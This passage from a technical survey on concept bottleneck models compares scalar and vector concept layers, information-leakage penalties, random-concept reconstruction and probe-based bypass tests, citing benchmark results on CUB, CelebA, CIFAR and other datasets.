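*Concept Embedding Models* compares this design with hard and soft scalar models, a hybrid that combines soft scores with a side channel, and a network trained without concept labels. The last two have the same total width as the vector model. All of the models use a linear label predictor, trained jointly with the rest of the model.

Three of the five tasks are synthetic. The first is XOR, described above. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the answer is whether the first two add up to more than zero. In Dot, the answer is whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction, but the concepts are only which side of a fixed line each arrow falls on. The other two tasks are CUB and one made from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes but the models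 get labels for only six of the attributes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column shows the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone, which follows from how each task is built.

| Task | Best from true concepts | Hard scalars | Soft scalars | Hybrid | Vectors | No concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometry | 75 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
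| Dot | 75 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CUB | 100 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | at least 25 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

In Trigonometry, soft scalars did as well as vectors. The true concepts are the signs of two hidden numbers, which determine the answer only when they agree, so in half of the cases they allow only a random guess. A single soft score per concept can also encode the size of the hidden number, which is the information the signs lack.

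Dot has the largest gap, 49 points, and combines the two problems. Two arrows on the same side of the line point in broadly the same direction three times out of four, so the true concepts should allow 75 percent accuracy. But "on the same side" is another exclusive or, and the scalar models stayed at chance. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the linear label predictor, and a different label predictor could have closed that part of the gap without vectors.

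The advantage on real photographs was smaller. On CUB, vectors beat soft scalars by four points, though their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. Koh and colleagues' joint scalar model reached about 80 percent in 2020, but it used a different image network, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

The hybrid nearly matched the vector model on every task except CUB, where its five training runs varied widely. Most of the accuracy thus came from having more numbers, whether or not they belonged to named concepts. Another result in *Concept Embedding Models* supports this. With labels for only 28 of the 112 CUB concepts, the vector model reached 76.8 percent accuracy and the hybrid 77.2. Dropping three quarters of the concept labels barely reduced the vector model's accuracy. This is a real advantage where labels are expensive, but it also suggests that the model's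 accuracy depended little on most of the named concepts. Very wide vectors were unnecessary, since performance levelled off at around 8 to 16 numbers per concept.

All the models predicted concepts about equally well. To compare their representations, the researchers grouped photographs by their representation of a concept and checked whether those in each group had the same true label for it. On the resulting alignment score, which runs from 0 to 100, vectors scored 86.1 on CUB, the hybrid 83.2 and soft scalars 80.8. The network without concept labels scored 82.1, higher than the soft scalars. The researchers suspect that some CUB concepts occur mainly in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. A high score on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept. The CelebA result is more convincing because the concepts there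 are spread evenly over the classes. Vectors scored 79.5, soft scalars 75.6 and the network without concept labels 71.7.

The vector and hybrid models differed most in how they responded to interventions. As the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the vector model's accuracy rose substantially on both CUB and CelebA. The hybrid's accuracy barely changed and soon fell behind even that of the scalar models. Since the vector and hybrid models have equal width, the difference must come from how each design arranges its numbers and trains on them. Vectors gained far more than scalars from corrections on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, but on CUB, where it is complete, jointly and independently trained soft scalar models tended to respond better than vectors.

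The researchers also set concepts to wrong values, to imitate mistakes by a human expert. The vector model withstood a few such errors better than the scalar models. *Concept Embedding Models* presents this as robustness and suggests that the vector for the wrong state still carries useful information about the task. But if the prediction stays correct despite a false value for the crest because the crest's vector also identifies the species, then the prediction depends less on whether the bird has a crest.

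### A layer that keeps the raw predictor

*ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the case for vectors further with a system that classifies children's brain tumours into four types from 199 microscope slides. Its concepts are five tissue features, such as necrosis (dead tissue), and five biomarkers, which laboratory tests detect. Each of its four subnetworks, called experts, uses the slide image, a graph of how the cells are arranged, or both. Every expert has its own concept layer with 16 numbers per concept.

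Wang and colleagues want this layer to keep information about the tumour type instead of "collapsing into a lossy scalar bottleneck". They therefore add a term to the mixture of a concept embedding model:

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i \, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^- + \psi_i(z)$$

Here $z$ is the expert's internal representation before any concepts, and $\psi_i$ is a learned projection that copies part of $z$ into the concept's 16 numbers. The concept score does not affect this term.

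The scores here are macro-F1, the average across tumour types of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. Using biomarkers alone, the vector model scored 0.749 and a scalar version 0.415. The best vector model scored 0.773, and a comparable network without concepts 0.799. Five yes-or-no biomarkers can carry up to five bits, and identifying one of four tumour types takes at most two, so a shortage of bits can't explain the scalar model's result. Perhaps the biomarkers don't determine the tumour type, or the scalar model trained badly. Concept supervision seemed to help when data were scarce. With 50 training slides, the concept model averaged 0.667 and the network without concepts 0.564, although results varied a lot between the five random subsets.

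Wang and colleagues try to explain the gap between vectors and scalars by estimating how much information each layer carries about the tumour type. They report 12.3 to 14.2 nats for vectors and at most 3.3 for scalars (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These figures are impossible because no layer can carry more information about the tumour type than the entropy of the type itself, which for four types is at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The estimates therefore can't show how much information the scalar layer lost.

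Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that their design preserves the raw expert predictor. The proof is correct for a layer that contains $z$ itself alongside the concept vectors and the projections, because a label predictor can give all the added numbers zero weight and so reproduce any prediction it could make from $z$ alone. But the paper's label predictor receives only the concept vectors, which are 160 numbers that the expert computes from the 256 in $z$. This step can lose information about the tumour type, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

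The actual design can often reproduce the raw predictor. Suppose a linear classifier on $z$ produces one score for each of the four tumour types. The projection for necrosis could copy those scores into four of its 16 positions, with the "present" and "absent" vectors set to zero there. The label predictor would use only those four positions, while the other 12 could still yield an accurate necrosis score for display. This model would be exactly as accurate as the linear classifier, but its predictions would not use any concept.

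An ordinary concept embedding model allows the same thing without the extra term. Wherever a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors hold the same number, their mixture holds that number too, whatever the concept's score, so correcting the score can't change it. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers each, the model has ample room to carry an ordinary classifier's output in these positions. Random interventions reward the label predictor for using true concept values where those help, but they don't penalise it for using the unchanging positions.

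The central objection to the capacity argument is that a layer that can reproduce the unconstrained predictor cannot force the prediction to depend on the concepts. The property that Wang and colleagues prove as a benefit is therefore also the weakness. Such a model could ignore the concepts, but training may still lead it to rely on them, since they are informative and the concept loss makes them easy to read from the layer.

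The pathology results give some reason for doubt. The expert that works from the cell graph has the most influence on the diagnosis of both high-grade and low-grade tumours, yet it recognises few of the concepts well, and its scores for cell density, cell division and the biomarker ALK1 are close to or below chance. In one high-grade case, the pathology report recorded frequent cell division and the model gave that concept a probability of 0.019, but the diagnosis was still right. An independent neuropathologist agreed with the model on the other five of the six leading concepts in that case. Removing the projection $\psi$ raised macro-F1 by two points in one version and lowered it by three in another, but results varied by 11 to 13 points between test folds. Wang and colleagues did not test how removing a concept affects the diagnosis, which they leave to future work.

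## The case for limiting information, not dimensions

Some researchers think that if unnamed information reaches the label predictor, the remedy is to limit that information directly rather than to choose between scalars and vectors. The number of dimensions doesn't determine how much information a representation carries. One soft crest score was enough to identify four species in the earlier example, while sixteen numbers carry at most one bit if they take one fixed set of values for every crested bird and another for every bird without a crest.

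### Sufficient but not minimal

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue for limiting information rather than dimensions. The concept loss penalises an encoder if the crest's part of the layer doesn't reveal whether the bird has a crest, but not if that part also stores other things. In the worst case, a single component could encode the whole photograph and still have a perfect concept loss. In statistical terms, training makes the component sufficient for its concept (it keeps everything about the concept) but doesn't make it minimal (it may keep other things as well).

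Write $Z_j$ for the component that represents concept $j$, $C_j$ for the concept's true value and $X$ for the photograph. Because the encoder computes the component from the photograph alone, the information in it splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(X; Z_j) = I(C_j; Z_j) + I(X; Z_j \mid C_j)$$

The information a component carries about the photograph has two parts. The first is about the concept, here whether the bird has a crest. The second is surplus, what the component still reveals about the photograph to someone who already knows the concept's value. The usual concept loss increases the first part but does not limit the second. The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues adds a term that reduces the surplus.

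They can't compute the surplus directly, so they train the encoder to make each component predictable from its concept. If "crest" or "no crest" is enough to predict the component, then the component contains nothing else. The encoder outputs a number $f_j(x)$ and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the result should be centred on a fixed target $t_j$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The standard measure of mismatch between two such bell curves (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is half the squared distance between their centres, so the full loss is

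$$\text{task loss} + \beta \cdot \text{concept loss} + \gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0$ and no noise, this is an ordinary jointly trained model.

### One concept, worked through

In the four-species example, the crest scores correspond to logits of about 2.94 for cardinals, 1.73 for jays, −1.73 for tanagers and −2.94 for crows. The concept loss allows the gap between cardinals and jays because both logits are on the right side of zero. Under the added term, a cardinal is almost at its target of 3 and has a penalty of 0.002, while a jay is 1.27 away and has a penalty of 0.80. Training therefore moves the jays towards the cardinals, and once both are at 3, the crest component no longer separates them. The term also penalises excessive confidence. For a crested bird, a logit of 5 has the same penalty as a logit of 1, whereas the usual concept loss keeps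 falling as the logit rises.

The noise also helps. Cardinals and jays start 1.2 apart, so a guess between them from a single noisy reading would be wrong about 27 percent of the time. Birds with and without a crest end up 6 apart, so the noise pushes a reading across the midpoint only about one time in 740.

A correction then needs no ad hoc percentile, because marking the crest as present means using the value the model has learned to associate with presence, which is centred on 3. The same method works for wider components. For a concept with several options, such as wing colour, Almudévar and colleagues use a target vector with a 3 in the position of the right colour and zeros elsewhere. One could likewise give the crest sixteen numbers and two fixed target vectors. The extra width would carry no extra information, unlike in a concept embedding model, where the "present" vector varies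 from photograph to photograph.

The added term can remove all the surplus only where the photograph determines the concept, because the encoder receives the photograph and not the label. Suppose that only 20 percent of the birds that look like the cardinal with its crest lying flat have a crest. The output that minimizes the average squared distance to the target is then $0.2 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot (-3) = -1.8$. The output therefore still varies with the encoder's uncertainty, which can indicate the species, as Lockhart and colleagues showed with overlapping blobs.

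### What the penalty removes and what it costs

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, leaving some relevant attributes off the concept list. On CUB, for example, they kept twelve random groups of attributes and withheld the rest. They trained one classifier to predict each withheld attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the concept layer. They measured the surplus as the second classifier's advantage over the first, as a percentage of the attribute's total uncertainty.

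Each cell in the table shows this surplus followed by accuracy on the main task, both in percent. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties, such as colour and position, and the task is to name the object's shape. AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Scalar model | Vector model | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
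| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 90.7 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The vector model had much more surplus than the scalar model on two datasets and about the same or slightly less on the other three, so the number of dimensions per concept is a poor guide to how much a layer leaks. The strong penalty removed all the surplus on MPI3D and Shapes3D but very little on CIFAR-10. This fits the limit described above, because every model recognised the concepts perfectly on MPI3D and Shapes3D, while concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 85 percent, which leaves a lot of uncertainty for the components to encode.

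Some of the surplus information was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the object's orientation doesn't affect the answer, but the scalar model's layer removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about it, and the vector model's layer removed 40.9 percent. The minimal models removed none at any penalty strength. So a layer can leak information even when doing so doesn't reduce the task loss, because nothing makes the encoder discard it.

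With a strong penalty, the model's accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this isn't a defect. The model still recognised the concepts equally well, so the lost accuracy must have come from information other than the concepts. Two comparison models that pass on sampled yes-or-no values both scored 24.2 percent on MPI3D and 29.7 percent on Shapes3D. These scores are almost the same as the strongly penalised model's, which suggests that the concepts alone support about this much accuracy.

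The weakly penalised model on Shapes3D is more worrying. Its surplus was only 2.5 percent, yet it classified every shape correctly when the concepts support only about 30 percent accuracy. Its layer must therefore still have carried the shape itself. The surplus does not reflect this because it covers the withheld attributes and not the answer. Anyone who chose $\gamma$ for low surplus and high accuracy would have picked this model, even though its accuracy depends little on its concepts.

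### Penalising all information about the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea but penalises all the information that the concept layer carries about the input. By the identity above, this includes the information about the concepts, which the model is supposed to keep. The weight $\beta$ on this penalty therefore can't be very high. In one of the paper's two versions of the loss, the concept term has a factor of $1 - \beta$, so at $\beta = 1$ the model would get no concept supervision. In the minimal model, by contrast, the weight on the surplus can rise without directly penalising information about the concepts.

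Galliamov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.5$, and their objective also rewards information about the answer with weight 1. One bit that helps to identify the species but belongs to no concept adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the penalty, so in principle the model should keep it. The objective mainly discourages information that helps with neither the concepts nor the answer, which is a weaker restriction than minimality.

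This may be part of why accuracy tended to rise rather than fall in their experiments. On CUB, a jointly trained soft model improved from 70.8 to 72.7 percent, and an independently trained hard model from 64.4 to 69.1. On aPY, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, the soft model improved from 79.7 to 86.0 percent, close to the 86.6 percent of a network without concepts. Changes on AwA2 were small and went in both directions. The CUB models also used the standard concept list, which is enough to determine the species, so removing other information need not have lowered accuracy.

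It is less clear that the method works by limiting information. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the layers carried about the input, and the plain concept bottleneck models carried less than the penalised ones. They attribute this to plain models compressing too much and losing useful features. That may be right, but then a reduction in information about the input can't explain why the penalised models did better. They also tried six values of $\beta$ and found no clear pattern. The results are decent evidence that the extra term improves training, and leakage scores fell too, but they don't show that a concept layer needs to carry less information in total.

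### Why meaningless names can work

Width can also grow by adding concepts, and this case gives the most striking support for the information argument. Many recent models avoid human concept labels by using a network such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images. It turns a photograph into a vector of $d$ numbers, often 512, and a phrase into a vector of the same length. The score for a concept is the dot product of the two vectors, up to scaling. Adding a concept only requires typing another phrase, so concept lists can become very long.

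Suppose that $d = 2$, that a photograph has the vector $(a, b)$, and that it shows a cat if $a - b$ is positive and a dog otherwise. The only two concepts are "body paint", with the vector (2, 1), and "side doors", with the vector (1, 1). Their scores are

$$s_1 = 2a + b, \qquad s_2 = a + b$$

Neither phrase is related to cats or dogs. But $2s_1 - 3s_2 = a - b$, so a label predictor with weights of 2 and −3 separates cats from dogs exactly as well as the original vector does, even though the explanation it displays would be about car parts.

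The same thing happens in any number of dimensions $d$. If $A$ is a matrix with one concept vector per row, the scores are $Az$ for an image vector $z$. If $A$ has $d$ random rows, they are almost certainly linearly independent, so $A$ has an inverse. For any linear classifier with weights $w$, the label predictor can then make the same predictions from the scores by using the weights $v$ that solve $v^\top A = w^\top$. This is why the proposition in *Concept Flow Models* needs only a number of random concepts proportional to $d$. The scores are the image vector in different coordinates, whatever the concepts are named.

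Fewer than $d$ scores are often enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study models that keep a trained network frozen and fit only a concept layer and a label predictor on top. They prove that if the network's representations lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, then $m$ random scores allow exact reconstruction for every image. Passing the scores through a reversible function doesn't prevent this if the label predictor can undo it. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 isn't reversible, but it only weakens the effect, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with 100 rounded random concepts.

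*Concept Flow Models* tests this with phrases drawn at random from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, where the image vectors have 512 numbers, 64 random phrases were enough for about 90 percent accuracy. The table below compares random phrases with concepts a language model generated for the task. "Flat" models pass all the scores to one label predictor, while "tree" models, explained below, split them up. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column is for a linear classifier on the image vectors themselves.

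| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, named | Tree, random | Tree, named | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 | 71.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 75.3 |

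In flat models, relevant names added 13 points of accuracy over random phrases on CUB, but only one or two on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Because random phrases do nearly as well on those two datasets, the named models' accuracy there is almost no evidence that they used the meanings of their concepts, though they may have. The car parts in the example above are also realistic. For a photograph of a cat, one flat model with relevant concepts had "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" among its most active concepts.

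### Counting the concepts a class uses

A natural response is to restrict how many concepts each prediction can combine. *VLG-CBM* introduced a measure for this, the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts that the label predictor uses for each class. For a linear label predictor with weights $W$ and $L$ classes, this is the average number of non-zero weights:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{y=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[W_{yi} \neq 0\big]$$

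A model can list 400 concepts but have an NEC of 10. Comparing models at the same NEC makes it harder for a model to gain accuracy just by listing more concepts.

The tree models reduce this number by design. They first sort an image into a broad group, such as animals or vehicles, and then into narrower ones, using a separate short list of concepts at each step. A cat's score therefore no longer depends directly on the concepts for telling cars from trucks. On CIFAR-10, the tree model had an NEC of 6.9, compared with 57.7 for the flat model with named concepts, and was slightly more accurate. Replacing the concepts with random phrases lowered the tree model's accuracy by 15 points and the flat model's by less than two.

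The tree makes random names less useful, but its accuracy with random phrases was still 76.5 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. When each of the tree's four branching points received as many random concepts as the whole flat model had, the two models had similar accuracy. NEC's general weakness is that it counts names rather than information, and seven soft scores can carry much more than seven bits.

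A short list of concepts may also be wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, argue that a model can be sparse and accurate while relying on concepts that aren't in the image. They therefore propose a measure that combines sparsity and accuracy with precision, the share of selected concepts that are present. The tree models have this problem too, as when one of them assigned "orange streaks" to a belted kingfisher that had none.

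### Swapping in the true rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues showed directly how a label predictor can hide bad concepts. They used artificial images of single objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, so a known rule determines the correct label from the concepts. They trained each model as usual, then replaced its learned label predictor with that rule. If each score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should hardly change.

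When the concept layer learned from images like those in the task, the learned predictor and the true rule both got 100 percent accuracy. When it learned from visually different images, such as abstract patterns, the learned predictor got 100 percent but the true rule got 21. When an object detector called Grounding DINO supplied the concept labels, the learned predictor got 100 percent and the true rule got 4, close to the roughly 3 percent expected from guessing. The learned predictor had adapted to whatever the scores measured.

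Random label errors alone don't cause this. When the researchers flipped 25 percent of the correct labels at random, the true rule still got 98 percent, because random errors average out during training. Errors that depend on the image don't average out, such as those from a detector that reports a boat whenever there is water. Minimality doesn't protect against these errors, because a component that perfectly matched the detector's labels and carried no other information would be minimal for the wrong concept.

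### The shuffled-label test

Park tests whether a model's accuracy depends on correct concept labels by retraining it with concept labels taken from other images, while keeping the class labels correct. One photograph of a fox might get the concept labels of a bus, and another those of an apple. Each concept stays as common as before, and concepts that usually occur together still do, but the concept labels contain no information about the image or its class. A model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than random guessing, which is 1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100.

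On CIFAR-100, the hard concept bottleneck model and Park's latent class model both scored 1.0 percent. A stochastic model, which treats the concept logits as correlated random variables, scored 5.0 percent. The label-free concept bottleneck model scored 65.3 percent, about the same as the 64.8 percent it reached with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the label-free model was also almost as accurate as with the original labels, while the hard and latent class models were at or near chance.

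The reconstruction argument explains the difference. A label-free model computes 892 continuous scores from a frozen image representation. If the training targets are shuffled similarities, the scores correspond to more or less arbitrary directions in that representation, and the label predictor can combine them as it would combine scores for random phrases. In a hard model, the best prediction for a shuffled concept is its overall frequency, which is the same for every image, so zeros and ones sampled from that probability contain no information about the image.

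There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. First, label-free models normally discard concepts that the network can't predict well, and Park had to turn this safeguard off because it would have removed every concept. The 65.3 percent therefore shows what the label predictor can do with meaningless scores, not that the normal procedure would accept them. Second, passing the test shows only that a model fails when the labels are meaningless, so a hard model that gives brown female cardinals a red belly could still pass. Park ran the test on four kinds of model, none of which used a vector per concept.

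### Small concept sets that match a teacher

If long lists invite reconstruction, one option is to find the shortest list that still works. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds such lists automatically. It starts with a frozen network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each representation using a few active units out of 8,192. Each unit is an unnamed candidate concept. The method also trains a "teacher", an ordinary classifier on the same frozen representation.

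The method then adds one concept at a time. It finds the images on which the current small model differs most from the teacher, then locates the parts of those images that the teacher uses and the small model doesn't. Among the units active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. An automated agent names the concepts only after selection ends.

The table shows how many concepts the method needed on six image datasets. The number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, from the teacher's accuracy. The other columns show the results when Stammer and colleagues picked units at random, and when they selected units as before but reduced each activation to yes or no.

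| Dataset | Classes | Selected | Picked at random | Selected, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 (+0.3) | 185 (+0.2) | 90 (+0.1) |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 (−1.8) | 129 (−1.4) | 89 (+0.3) |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 (+0.3) | 265 (+0.4) | 141 (−0.9) |
| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 (−0.3) | 150 (−0.9) | 79 (−1.2) |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 (+1.1) | 231 (+1.0) | 335 (+0.7) |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 (−2.2) | 428 (−11.7) | 465 (−4.6) |

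A method that is free to choose its concepts can therefore use one number per concept without losing much accuracy. But matching the teacher is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because randomly picked units came about as close on five of the six datasets, although more of them were needed. The main benefit of careful selection is a list short enough for a person to check. The chosen units were also more coherent, meaning that the image regions that most strongly activated each unit were more alike.

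The last column supports limiting information rather than dimensions. Restricting activations to yes or no increased the number of concepts on every dataset and more than doubled it on three. The strength of an activation must therefore have carried useful information that the number of concepts doesn't reflect. Stammer and colleagues say leakage is bounded because each concept is a single number. The earlier results with soft scores suggest that this bound is loose, although their yes-or-no version has a firm bound.

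Another limitation they acknowledge is that the method selects concepts that agree with the teacher, whether or not those concepts are correct. If the teacher recognises a dog breed by the furniture in the background, the small model will probably do so too. The hope is that a reviewer would notice a furniture concept more easily among 37 concepts than among thousands.

### What strict minimality discards

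The main reply to the minimal model is that it throws away information the task needs. Suppose every component depends on the photograph only through its own concept's true value. The whole layer then can't say more about the answer than the true concepts do, so

$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; C)$$

whatever the width. The missing $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is gone, and Fano's bound, which soft scores could evade, applies again. Even with a thousand numbers per concept, a strictly minimal model would still confuse the cardinal with the pyrrhuloxia, and it couldn't record whether a crest is raised or flat.

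Supporters of minimality can answer that a model with inadequate concepts ought to perform badly, because its designers then know to improve the list of concepts. This is reasonable during development but harder to defend in a hospital, where the extra errors affect patients. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and defends some leakage as useful. Almudévar and colleagues themselves suggest a compromise for future work, which is to keep the named components minimal and add one unnamed component for whatever else the task requires. This would put the extra information in a known place, but it would also let the label predictor bypass the concepts.

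The loss of accuracy from enforcing minimality depends on the concept list. On CUB, even with more than half of the attribute groups withheld, a medium penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6 to 77.4 percent. It reduced the estimated surplus from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, a difference close to the margin of error. On MPI3D, where the concepts contain little information about the object's shape, the same setting left a surplus of 6.7 percent and cut accuracy by more than half, to 46 percent.

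## What recall and probes show

A concept layer of any width is useful only if the model recognises the concepts it displays. Most papers report this as concept accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no concept predictions that match the labels. That number is hard to interpret when most concepts are absent. Suppose a photograph shows 10 of 100 listed concepts. A model that marks no concepts is right about the 90 absent ones, so its accuracy is 90 percent, but its concept recall (the share of present concepts it marks) is zero.

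Suppose another model marks 20 concepts, 8 of which are present. It correctly classifies those 8 and 78 of the 90 absent ones, so its accuracy is 86 percent, lower than the accuracy of the model that marks nothing. Its recall is 80 percent. Recall can mislead too, because a model that marks all 100 concepts has perfect recall. It therefore needs to be read alongside precision, the share of marked concepts that are present. Precision is 40 percent for the model that marks 20 concepts and 10 percent for the one that marks all 100.

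*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model for detecting signs of pain in sheep's faces. Most of the sheep weren't in pain, and for each region of the face the most common state covered 86 to 89 percent of the annotations. The model's concept accuracy was 80.1 percent, lower than the 86.9 percent achieved by always choosing the most common state. But its balanced recall, which counts rare states as much as common ones, was 56.3 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for that rule.

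Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) also consider accuracy unsuitable for rare concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, they instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent however rare the concept is.

No published study seems to compare the concept recall of scalar and vector models that share an encoder, so it remains unclear whether wider layers find more of the concepts that are present. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) is one of the few papers to report recall. It used GPT-4o to check which of the concepts associated with the correct class were visible in each image, then counted how many of those were among the tested model's highest-scoring concepts. The paper compares methods rather than widths,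 and it notes that the check covers only a subset of the concepts.

The nearest substitute is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, which compares a scalar model with a concept embedding model (16 numbers per concept) built on the same type of image network. Width made little difference to how well the models recognised concepts. With per-species labels, concept accuracy was 94.8 percent for the scalar model and 94.9 percent for the embedding model, with AUCs of 89.4 and 90.2. With per-image labels, accuracy was 80.2 and 79.8 percent, with AUCs of only 64.0 and 66.6. A third model, limited to small patches of the image, had the lowest accuracy on the per-image labels (74.8 percent) but the highest AUC (70.2).

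### Perfect recall with unused concepts

Even perfect recall would not show that the answer depends on the concepts. Give each concept two numbers, $z_i = (c_i, u_i)$, where $c_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $u_i$ is anything else the encoder computes from the image. The model displays $c_i$, so its recall and precision are both perfect. Now let the label predictor compute the score for a species as

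$$\sum_i w_i u_i$$

None of the displayed concepts appear in this sum, so switching one from present to absent doesn't change the answer. If the $u_i$ hold the output of an ordinary classifier, the model is also accurate.

A scalar model has only one number per concept, but it can still rely on something other than the concepts' yes-or-no values. Parisini and colleagues trained two scalar models on images of simple coloured objects with six concepts, giving the concept loss ten times more weight in one than in the other. Both had 100 percent concept accuracy and a perfect F1 score, which combines recall and precision, and both classified every object correctly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with the heavier concept loss still classified the objects correctly, but the other model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. That model's thresholded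 predictions were already correct, so its label predictor must have relied on differences between scores on the same side of the threshold.

### Probes on the concept scores

A probe can detect this kind of information. Earlier probes predicted a concept from the representation. The probe here is a simple classifier that receives only a trained model's concept scores and learns to predict the species from them. If the model is more accurate than any classifier could be from the scores alone, its label predictor must be using something else. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* calls the measured difference the bypass gap:

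$$\text{bypass gap} = \text{model's accuracy} - \text{probe's accuracy}$$

A gap of zero proves much less, because the model in the two-number example could have no gap if its concepts happened to identify the species, even though its label predictor doesn't use them.

A large gap can also mislead if the probe is too simple. In the exclusive-or task, two perfect concept scores determine the answer, but a linear probe can't combine them correctly. An accurate vector model would therefore show a large gap even if it used no information beyond those two concepts. This matters less on CUB with per-species labels, where a linear classifier can separate the species using the true concepts.

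### How much the true concepts support

For a baseline, the researchers trained classifiers on the true per-image annotations of the 112 CUB concepts, without the photographs. They excluded the per-species labels because a classifier could use them to look up the species. They tried a linear classifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5 percent of the birds.

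This figure is a reference point that a model can exceed, because the annotations are noisy and a network may detect degrees of redness that a yes-or-no annotation loses. But the annotated concepts alone can't explain why many concept models exceed 70 percent on CUB.

The annotations also raise doubts about very high concept accuracy. They agree with the per-species labels on only about 82 percent of image–concept pairs, and on 84 percent when the annotators were most certain. A model whose predictions matched the annotations exactly would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82 percent under the usual labels. The researchers conclude that accuracies well above this come from recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts, whether or not they are visible. This probably explains much of the high accuracy, but some of the disagreement is annotator error. A model that identified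 visible concepts more accurately than the annotators did could exceed 82 percent without inferring them from the species.

### The gap between scores and answers

The table gives species accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Exact" probes received the concept scores unchanged, and "rounded" probes received each score rounded to yes or no.

| Labels | Model | Model's own | Exact probe | Rounded probe | Bypass gap |
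|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | Scalar | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 |
| Per species | Vector | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| Per image | Scalar | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| Per image | Vector | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 |

The researchers caution that the scalar and vector gaps are not directly comparable. The scalar model's label predictor was trained together with its encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores. This difference may account for part of the scalar gap, but the researchers had no second probe to test this. A scalar bottleneck passes on only its scores, so its true gap should be zero, and the measured gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points are best read as a rough estimate of the method's error. Compared with that error, the vector model's 7.2-point gap suggests that its predictions use more than the scores, and its 15.3-point gap is strong evidence that they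 do.

The researchers also trained the same kind of linear probe on the vector model's full vectors. It reached 75.0 percent accuracy with per-species labels and 68.6 percent with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy in both cases. The vectors therefore contain the species information that the probe on the scores couldn't find.

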